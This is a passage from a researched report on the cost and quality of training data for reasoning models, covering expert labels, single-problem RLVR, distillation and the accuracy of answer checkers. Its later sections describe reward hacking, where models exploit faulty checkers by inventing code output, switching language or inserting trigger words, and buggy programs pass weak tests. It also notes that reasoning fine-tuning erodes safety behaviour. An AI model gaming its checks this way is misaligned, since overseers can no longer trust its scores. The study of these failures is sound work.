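| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved by more than half on both tasks, though it remained far from the experts' level. The smaller model gained essentially nothing in accuracy, but it needed only a few hundred labels to do as well as it had with 100,000. (The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.)

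It is unclear how much of this came from choosing the right ads, because the expert sets also had more accurate labels and a higher share of ads that broke the policy (about 40%, against 5% in the crowd sets). Krause and Chang did not report a run in which experts labelled randomly chosen ads, which would have separated these causes. They say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement exceeded about 0.8, so choosing the right ads cannot make up for careless labelling.

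The saving in money is smaller than the saving in labels. At $0.20 to $0.50 each, 100,000 crowd labels cost $20,000 to $50,000. If two experts judge each of 650 ads, the expert set is cheaper as long as one judgement costs less than about $15 to $38. At $90 an hour, $15 pays for ten minutes of an expert's time, which should be ample for an ad but not for a legal contract. Fewer labels can also be enough in RLVR. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) beat full supervision with only 57.9% of the questions, and with answers for only 29.3%.

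### Training on a single problem

Public sets of checked maths problems are large. MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, has 7,500 for training, DAPO-Math-17K has about 17,000, and DeepScaleR has about 40,000. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training on one problem could work almost as well as training on a thousand.

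"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Training it on a single geometry problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training it instead on 1,209 problems from the DeepScaleR dataset gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

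Another problem that worked nearly as well involves finding the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. Before any training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it could already do the mathematics. Training on nearly every other single problem that the researchers tried also raised the MATH500 score by about 28 points or more. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward.

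Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The untrained model often rambled without reaching a final answer. Rewarding it for any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, raised its MATH500 score to 65.4%. Also checking the answer to the sail problem brought the score to 72.8%. About four-fifths of the gain therefore needed no gold answer.

The rest of the gain seems to come mostly from ability the model already had. Placing the sail problem in the prompt as an example raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average across six tests from 22.4% to 37.4% without changing any weights. RLVR on the same problem raised it to 40.2%. One problem about a sail can prompt a model to use number theory it has already learned, though it cannot teach the subject. Even random rewards raise Qwen's maths scores.

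Models with less mathematical knowledge gain less. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before | One problem | Full set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six maths tests | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | Wang and colleagues |
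| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six maths tests | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, six maths tests | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 | Wu and colleagues |
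| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KOR-Bench "Operation" problems | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 | Wu and colleagues |

Training on a single example did not help Qwen with the SynLogic puzzles, few of which it could already solve. It solved 1.5% of them before training and did no better after training on one puzzle, but training on the full set raised its score to 42.6%. Llama did gain from a single example on the Operation problems, most of which it could already solve, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Qwen's maths scores still warrant some caution. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, which suggests that it had seen some of the test during pretraining. Wu and colleagues found no such copying on the Operation problems.

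In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of problems from 8 to 2,048. For Qwen models on maths and science, the number made almost no difference. When trained on eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum training reward within 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. The Llama model then stopped improving on the test. The Llama models were memorising answers, often with reasoning that did not support them, and needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new ones. After more pretraining on mathematics and SFT on reasoning traces, a Llama model could also learn from small sets.

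The savings in these experiments are also smaller than they look. Wang and colleagues ranked their candidate problems by first training on all 1,209, so finding the best one required 1,209 gold answers. Wu and colleagues found that randomly chosen problems did somewhat worse for Qwen on MATH500, at 58.7% and 63.0%. The best single-problem run also took about 2,000 steps with 1,024 attempts each, or about two million attempts at one geometry problem.

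A training run on a handful of problems is most useful to a buyer as a test. If it produces most of the desired improvement, the model already had the ability, and ordering thousands of similar problems would waste money. If it produces little, the model needs hundreds or thousands of problems, and perhaps more pretraining or demonstrations first.

### Pass rates matter more than the count

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 maths problems from public datasets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved about 81% of the problems on every attempt and 6.3% on none. Only 12.2% had both right and wrong attempts.

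In a controlled comparison, 862 problems with mixed outcomes trained the model better than a representative set of 6,922 problems that included those 862. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average on eight maths tests by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. If a developer had paid $100 for each of the 78,000 answers, each useful answer would have cost about $820.

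Mixing difficulty levels also helps when the training set is small. In *Learning from Less* (2026), which used program-generated tasks, training on 100 examples was stable when their difficulty was mixed but not when they were all easy. With 200 easy examples, training was stable.

Several people who build RL tasks told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never solves may be impossible. The minimum also depends on how many rollouts the developer can run. At pass rate $p$, the chance that $G$ rollouts contain at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$.

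| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |

A task with a 2% pass rate is nearly useless to a developer who samples eight rollouts per group, because only about 15% of groups contain a success. With 64 rollouts per group, about 73% do. More compute can therefore make hard tasks usable, although a lone success in 64 still moves the model much less than an even split would.

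At the upper end, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The task still produces a training signal, since 94% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. But the model has little left to gain from it, and the same compute could go to a harder task.

A problem's pass rate depends on the model and the set-up, so a vendor cannot supply one figure that holds for every buyer. When Lu and colleagues changed the model, 32.3% of the problems in one subset moved between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". When they let gpt-oss-120b write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt instead of 16,000, the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, so it had failed many of them only because it ran out of tokens.

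A buyer should therefore test a sample of tasks on its own model before paying for the batch. Making 64 attempts at a task costs about $19 at the earlier price of $0.30 per 20,000-token trace, far less than the $1,320 in the worked example.

### Labels expire as models improve

Training raises a model's pass rates, which leaves fewer problems it can still learn from. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. After the fifth pass, further training on the same correct answers raised the model's success rate on the training problems from about 69% to 77%, but its score on new problems stayed near 72%.

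The same thing happens from one generation of models to the next. On Big-Math, the public collection that Bay and Yearick analysed, 44% of groups of eight rollouts would give Llama-3.1-8B no update. For the much stronger gpt-oss-120b, the figure was about 88% on Lu and colleagues' collection. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but most public maths problems are clearly too easy for the stronger model.

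Hard tasks can gain value as training proceeds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% become learnable later. Sound tasks that are still too hard are therefore worth keeping, while a large stock of easy ones loses value quickly. Retired tasks remain useful for training smaller models. Demonstrations of format also stay useful longer, because each new base model has to learn the format again.

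A developer should therefore budget for RL tasks as a recurring expense. If it wants 1,000 tasks in the useful range for each new model, and the pass rate on half its current tasks rises above 70% before the next model arrives, it must buy 500 replacements per generation. At $1,320 each, these cost $660,000. The replacements must also be harder than the tasks they replace, so experts need more hours to write and check each one.

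## Buying reasoning traces from a stronger model

For a few cents, a stronger model can write a worked solution that would take an expert an hour. Distillation fine-tunes a student model on such solutions. A suitable teacher model, where one exists, is by far the cheapest source of reasoning traces. But the student learns the teacher's errors and habits along with its skills, and the owners of the strongest models restrict their use for distillation.

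### The procedure

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a distillation dataset. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions. They can come from exams, web forums or another model, and they need no answers yet.
2. Remove duplicates and any question that closely resembles one in the evaluation tests. Doing this early avoids paying for traces that the developer will throw away.
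3. Sample one or more traces per question from the teacher.
4. Discard the traces that end in a wrong answer. This needs a gold answer to every question.
5. Fine-tune the student on the remaining traces.
6. Evaluate the student on new problems. This also needs gold answers, but standard tests have only 30 to 500 problems.

The choice of questions matters a great deal. With R1 as the teacher, a student trained on the best source of programming questions scored 17.2 points higher on average than one trained on the worst. Mixing the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over questions written by models, so a developer need not pay people to write questions either.

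### Dropping the correctness filter

Only the fourth step can require paid labels, and several experiments suggest that a developer can often skip it. Guha and colleagues had R1 write 63,200 solutions to maths questions, then compared ways of choosing 31,600 of them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model averaged 41.6 over eight tests when the solutions were chosen at random, and 40.0 when they were chosen from those a GPT model had approved.

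In an earlier dataset from the same project, filtering the traces helped the larger student but hurt the smaller one. Training on checked traces instead of unchecked ones raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 62.1 to 64.5 and lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 45.0 to 41.9.

Filters also remove useful examples. When the researchers replaced a model-based answer check with a stricter matching program, the dataset shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 44.0% to 22.7%. The program probably rejected many correct answers written in unexpected forms. Removing proof questions, which have no final answer to compare, also lowered the average score.

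A trace with a wrong answer can still be useful because most of its steps may be sound. If a teacher correctly works out that Weng earns $0.20 a minute, then multiplies by 55 minutes instead of 50, only the last few tokens are wrong. Training on such traces is safest in subjects the student already knows. If a teacher misapplies one of the insurer's unpublished claims rules, the student has no other source for the right rule.

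### How many traces to buy

DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The training set had about 800,000 examples, including the 600,000 filtered reasoning examples described earlier. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that one student averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning alone. Mistral found a much smaller gap with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.71 against 58.91. A small model that rarely solves a hard problem learns little from RLVR, but it can learn from every token of a trace.

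Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got much of the benefit of training on about 59,000 traces from only 1,000. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They then removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, and sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the selected set, s1K, took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on a random 1,000 traces gave 36.7%, and training on the full set gave 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between s1K and the full set is one problem.

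The researchers raised the score further, to 56.7%, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They also showed that accuracy rose with the length of thinking. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models without distillation, and attributed it mainly to cutting the thinking short at the lower length settings. The 1,000 traces produced the jump to 50.0%, but they don't explain why accuracy rose with thinking length.

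Selecting 1,000 traces shortened training but did not reduce the number of traces or reference solutions needed. Muennighoff and colleagues generated about 59,000 traces to find their 1,000, and graded the two Qwen models against reference solutions on about 51,000 questions. Most of those solutions came from public collections.

LIMO is another hand-picked set of about 1,000 hard questions. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LIMO, on an improved s1K and on samples of their own data, and their own data gave better results at every size they compared. Scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and on many tests up to about a million. A thousand traces can bring out abilities that a capable 32-billion-parameter model already has, but a smaller student gains a lot from more.

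The scores below come from Muennighoff and colleagues for the 32-billion-parameter models and from Guha and colleagues for the 7-billion-parameter ones.

| Model | Traces and teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1-32B, with "Wait" | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 15.0 | 70.8 |
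| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 800,000 from R1 | 51.3 | 88.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million from QwQ-32B | 69.0 | 90.0 |

Later work soon surpassed all of these results. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's on the same 1,000 questions raised the s1 model's AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 60.0%. OpenThinker3-7B then beat s1-32B on AIME 2024 with less than a quarter of the parameters, and it beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by 17.7 points. Guha and colleagues also claim a 20.5-point lead over that student on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but this lead is less certain because they give the student's score as 33.2% in one place and 48.8% in another. On AIME 2024, OpenThinker3-7B was slightly behind AceReason, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 71.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 92.3%.

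A developer with few questions can also buy several traces for each one. With the dataset fixed at 31,600 science examples, 16 traces per question gave an average score of 36.2, compared with 35.0 for one trace per question. In maths, four traces per question worked best and 16 came second. At 16 traces per question, a dataset of 31,600 examples needs fewer than 2,000 questions, and the same number of gold answers if the developer keeps the filter.

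### What 100,000 traces cost

The traces in the OpenThoughts data average about 11,600 tokens, so 100,000 traces contain about 1.16 billion tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, Grok 4's price in August 2025, generating them would cost about $17,400.

Cheaper teachers are available. Guha and colleagues paid DeepSeek roughly $300 per 31,600 traces. They also ran an open model, QwQ-32B, on their own hardware, which took 22,000 processor-hours for 1.2 million traces. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the seven processor-hours used for s1 at "a few tens of dollars", which suggests a rental price of around $3 or more per processor-hour.

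If the teacher is right 63% of the time, as R1 was on the s1K questions, a developer needs about 159,000 attempts to get 100,000 correct traces. At 16 attempts per question, filtering the attempts requires about 9,900 gold answers.

| Source of 100,000 traces | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, 2025 | About $950 |
| QwQ-32B on rented processors at $3 an hour | About $5,500 |
| Model at $15 per million tokens, no filter | $17,400 |
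| The same model, keeping only correct traces | About $27,600 |
| Gold answers for that filter, at $100 each | About $990,000 more |
| Experts writing one solution an hour, at $90 an hour | $9 million |

The experts cost about 500 times as much as the $15 model, and their solutions would be far shorter. If they wrote solutions as long as the model's, at 11,600 tokens or roughly 8,700 words each, typing one at 40 words a minute would take more than three and a half hours, and the total cost would rise to about $33 million. A developer also can't simply collect such traces from the web. Guha and colleagues searched a large web corpus, and the closest matches did not resemble a reasoning model's long traces.

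Gold answers cost far more than the traces if the developer has to buy them, which is why the experiments without a filter matter so much. At these prices, it is well worth checking on a small pilot set whether the filter helps.

### Why students rarely pass their teachers

The SFT objective itself limits what a student can learn by imitation. If $T$ is the teacher's distribution over responses to question $q$, the student's expected score under that objective is

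$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim T}\big[\log P_\theta(s\mid q)\big]=-H(T)-\text{KL}(T\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the student cannot change it. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the student's distribution matches the teacher's exactly. If the teacher is right 74% of the time, a student that matches it exactly will be too. In practice, most students score lower than their teachers. For example, OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, averaged 64.2.

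Training only on the teacher's correct responses gives the student a chance to outperform the teacher. Guha and colleagues tried this on classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, a task R1 got right 73.9% of the time. They sampled five traces from R1 for each of 2,000 opinions and kept those whose answer matched the expert label. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the kept traces reached 82.8%, up from 27.1%. Keeping the traces that matched R1's majority vote instead gave 81.9% and needed no expert labels for training.

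A specialist student can therefore beat a general teacher on a narrow task. A developer who wants the student to beat the teacher on a broad range of problems usually adds reinforcement learning after distillation, and so again needs problems whose answers can be checked.

A good average score can also hide unreliable reasoning. Guha and colleagues gave OpenThinker-32B several versions of one simple puzzle that all required the same reasoning. It solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. Models also trained with reinforcement learning were just as inconsistent, so imitation alone may not be the cause. Two OpenAI models were much more consistent. Testing a student on reworded versions of the same problem is a cheap way to detect this weakness.

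Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can also undo earlier safety training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave fully harmful responses to 14.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while OpenThinker3-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning traces, did so for 55.5%. The fine-tuning data included no safety examples, so a developer would need to add them.

### Matching the traces to the student

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B overall, but students trained on QwQ's traces outscored those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with maths questions. With the s1K questions, a student trained on Claude 3.7's traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 56.7% with R1's traces. Students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored only 0.5 on programming. That model often leaves out the markers that show where its code begins, so the scoring program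 cannot find the code, and its students probably learned to do the same. A pilot with a few thousand traces from each candidate teacher would reveal such problems before the main purchase.

Training on long traces can make a small student's output worse. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's paper on a family of small models, reports that the 3-billion-parameter version became wordy and repetitive after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and that some of its responses never ended. The developers fixed much of this with logit distillation, in which the student learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token instead of just the token the teacher chose. After "comes to $", for example, the student would learn that "10" is very likely and how unlikely each alternative is. Mistral had these probabilities because it owned the teacher, but a developer that buys only text does not get them.

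Unusually long responses are an early sign that a student model is getting problems wrong. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 7,817 tokens when it was right and 18,198 when it was wrong, although harder problems account for some of the difference.

Shortening the traces helps only if the right part is cut. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed a stretch from the middle of traces, about 20% of all tokens. Average scores over three tests rose from 73.51 to 75.19 for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 65.78 to 67.50 for an 8-billion one, and from 58.97 to 60.04 for a 4-billion one. Keeping only the beginning or only the end lowered the scores of both smaller models. The middle often contains repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model can fill the gap from its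 own knowledge.

The gains are small and do not mean that short traces are better in general. When Guha and colleagues kept only traces of up to 2,048 tokens, scores fell by a third, partly because the dataset also shrank. Removing the passages where the teacher reconsiders its work cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 300 and halved scores. Trimming the middle of a trace saves only training compute, since the developer has already paid for the whole trace.

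A student model may learn more from traces in its own style. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) trained three versions of Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on different sets of explanations for about 3,500 maths problems. A stronger "expert" model wrote the first set, Mistral-Small rephrased the expert's work for the second, and Mistral-Small wrote the third itself from the question and the final answer. On GPQA, the three versions scored 36.4%, 38.4% and 45.2% respectively. Before any training, the model had scored 40.2% when asked to answer and then justify its answer, so training on the expert's explanations made it worse.

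Sin and colleagues think the model learned less from the expert because the expert's style was unfamiliar. But on three other tests, the versions differed by about a point or less. The study compared the three sources on only one model. Its explanations came after the answer, so the results show little about traces that a model uses to reach an answer. Self-written explanations also need gold answers, although writing traces from answers alone can save the cost of a teacher.

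### When no teacher is available

The first model to reach a new level of ability has no stronger model to copy. R1-Zero had to learn from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Models trained on R1's traces avoided the expense of this training because DeepSeek had already paid for it. A frontier laboratory still has to buy hard problems and reliable checkers.

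Other developers may not be allowed to use the best model as a teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Whether an insurer's internal claims model counts as a competitor depends on the wording of the terms, so the insurer should settle that before it buys any traces.

Some providers also hide the full reasoning trace. OpenAI, for example, shows users only a summary of its reasoning models' thinking. Guha and colleagues note that small models could learn from long traces only once those from models such as Gemini, QwQ and R1 became visible. A summary leaves out much of the checking and backtracking that mattered in their experiments.

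In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms. That is 160 times the number of traces in the example above. Anthropic said it was improving its detection of such traffic and tightening its checks on new accounts.

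Open models avoid most of these problems, because a developer can run them privately and see the whole trace. QwQ-32B was the best teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments, and its Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid training other models on its output.

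## How accurate answer keys and checkers must be

Distillation can still work when some answers are wrong, but RLVR depends entirely on the key or checker that sets the rewards. The damage from wrong rewards depends more on whether the model can learn to earn them than on how many there are. Random errors mostly slow training, while a checker that makes the same error every time can teach the model to give wrong answers.

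### Where wrong rewards come from

Four kinds of fault in a key or checker produce wrong rewards.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answer | The key says Weng earned $12 for 50 minutes of babysitting | Rejects correct attempts and accepts any that make the same mistake |
| Incomplete key | The question asks for an integer whose square is 9, and the key lists only 3 | Rejects −3 |
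| Comparison rule that misses equivalent forms | The key says 1/2 and the attempt says 0.5 | Rejects correct attempts |
| Weak tests | The tests for a sorting program never include repeated numbers | Accepts a program that deletes repeats |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare maths answers almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers. Test suites usually make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. An automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults.

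Two rates describe these errors. The false negative rate is the share of correct attempts that the checker rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 400 are correct:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 correct attempts | 360 | 40 |
| 600 wrong attempts | 30 | 570 |

The checker rejects 40 of the 400 correct attempts, a false negative rate of 10%, and accepts 30 of the 600 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Its true positive rate, the share of correct attempts it accepts, is 90%. All three rates depend on the model as well as the checker. For example, a fault in how the checker reads fractions doesn't affect the rates if the model never writes fractions.

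### Gains from random rewards

Some experiments suggested that the accuracy of rewards hardly mattered. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. They also report that most of Qwen's gain from random rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a test newer than the model.

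Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. They think it favours habits the model already has. Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that the training brings out test answers that Qwen memorised during pretraining. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the effect of clipping is too weak, and that random rewards reinforce few mistakes because a strong model makes few wrong attempts.

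None of these explanations fully accounts for an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it began training on more carefully chosen text. Both versions then trained on identical attempts at arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. A program had generated the problems, so the models could not have memorised a public test.

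Random rewards are no substitute for a key, however, because the results vary widely between runs. When the attempts came from the earlier version, one run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues treat the response to random rewards as a measure of what the model can almost do already. A developer whose model improves with a doubtful key should therefore repeat the run with random rewards, and again with rewards for format alone, before crediting the key for the improvement.

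### What wrong labels cost

Another problem with the experiments on wrong answers was that some of the "wrong" answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-checked the set that Shao and colleagues had used, which consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked as incorrect. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and other answers matched the key but were written in a form the program did not recognise.

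Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong. A model trained on these scored 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting some answer in a box. Training on random integers as answers left the model worse than before training.

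The paper calls the earlier findings of robustness invalid. That is fair for the experiments with wrong answers, but its re-check does not affect the result with random rewards, which used no answer key.

Average accuracy fell at every error rate Zhu and Kang tested, from a drop of 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. They also tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one designed to correct for noise, which they gave the true error rate. With half the answers wrong, all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

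Errors made by human annotators had a similar effect. BIRD is a public dataset that pairs questions about a database with the SQL queries that retrieve the answers. Such pairs are easy to get wrong because a phrase like "best customers" could mean those who placed the most orders or those who spent the most. Zhu and Kang checked 600 pairs and found errors in 372, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original pairs and on the corrected ones. Correction raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points without adding any questions.

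### Noise that training averages out

A month later, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reported that training on programming tasks tolerates much more noise in the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the April version found little damage from noise of up to 15%. A revised version adds runs and is more cautious. For that version, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and deliberately corrupted the test results. The final score stayed within 1 point of the score from training with uncorrupted results at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

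The way they added noise explains most of this tolerance. With probability $p$, they reversed every test result in a group of rollouts, which also reverses every advantage. If a rollout's correct advantage is $A$, its average advantage becomes

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average push is therefore 60% as strong as it would be without noise, and still in the right direction. The errors were redrawn each time a question came up, so a question that pushed the model the wrong way on one pass would probably push it the right way on the next. Reversing the grades of individual rollouts did more damage, because it changes which rollouts in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

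Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30% of questions.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller checker, the training reward kept rising after the real score had begun to fall. These were single runs, but they suggest that the claim in the paper's title holds for only some imperfect checkers.

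The noise that Zhu and Kang studied was the same on every pass, so a wrong answer in the key always rewarded the same mistake, one that Qwen had already made by itself. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by distinguishing random errors, which tend to cancel out, from errors that follow the model's own mistakes and reinforce them.

### Errors that a model can learn

A wrong gold answer does the most harm when the model sometimes produces it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label active. If the key for the babysitting problem gives $12, a model that sometimes fails to convert minutes into hours will learn to make that mistake more often. The model learns nothing from the question if the answer in the key is "purple", because no attempt earns a reward.

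Wasted questions still reduce the gain from training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths questions and replaced some answers with text that the model was very unlikely to write. The model averaged 44.5 on six maths tests with 10% of the answers replaced and 36.1 with 50% replaced, compared with 24.8 before training.

Faults in a checker can do worse damage, because a model may be able to use one trick to earn rewards on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into a checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two small models with it.

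| Fault in the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some rewards at random | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower, while the model learns to avoid the format |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower; Qwen learned to answer in Chinese |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
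| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The "python" fault lowered accuracy more because the model included the word by writing code and making up the output, whereas it could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly.

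Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to all the responses containing a pattern. When a pattern was common at the start, a negative average led to collapse, and a positive average made accuracy level off.

The starting error rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy would suffer. Accepting answers within a certain distance above or below the right one limited accuracy. Accepting only those on one side limited it more, especially for OLMo, even though this rule accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

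Real faults may be harder to exploit than these planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps with each of two sets of tests for the same 250 MBPP tasks. The original set has about three tests per task, and the stricter set has about 105. The original tests' errors are persistent, because they accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance.

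The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and found real bugs in about 48%. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for the gap.

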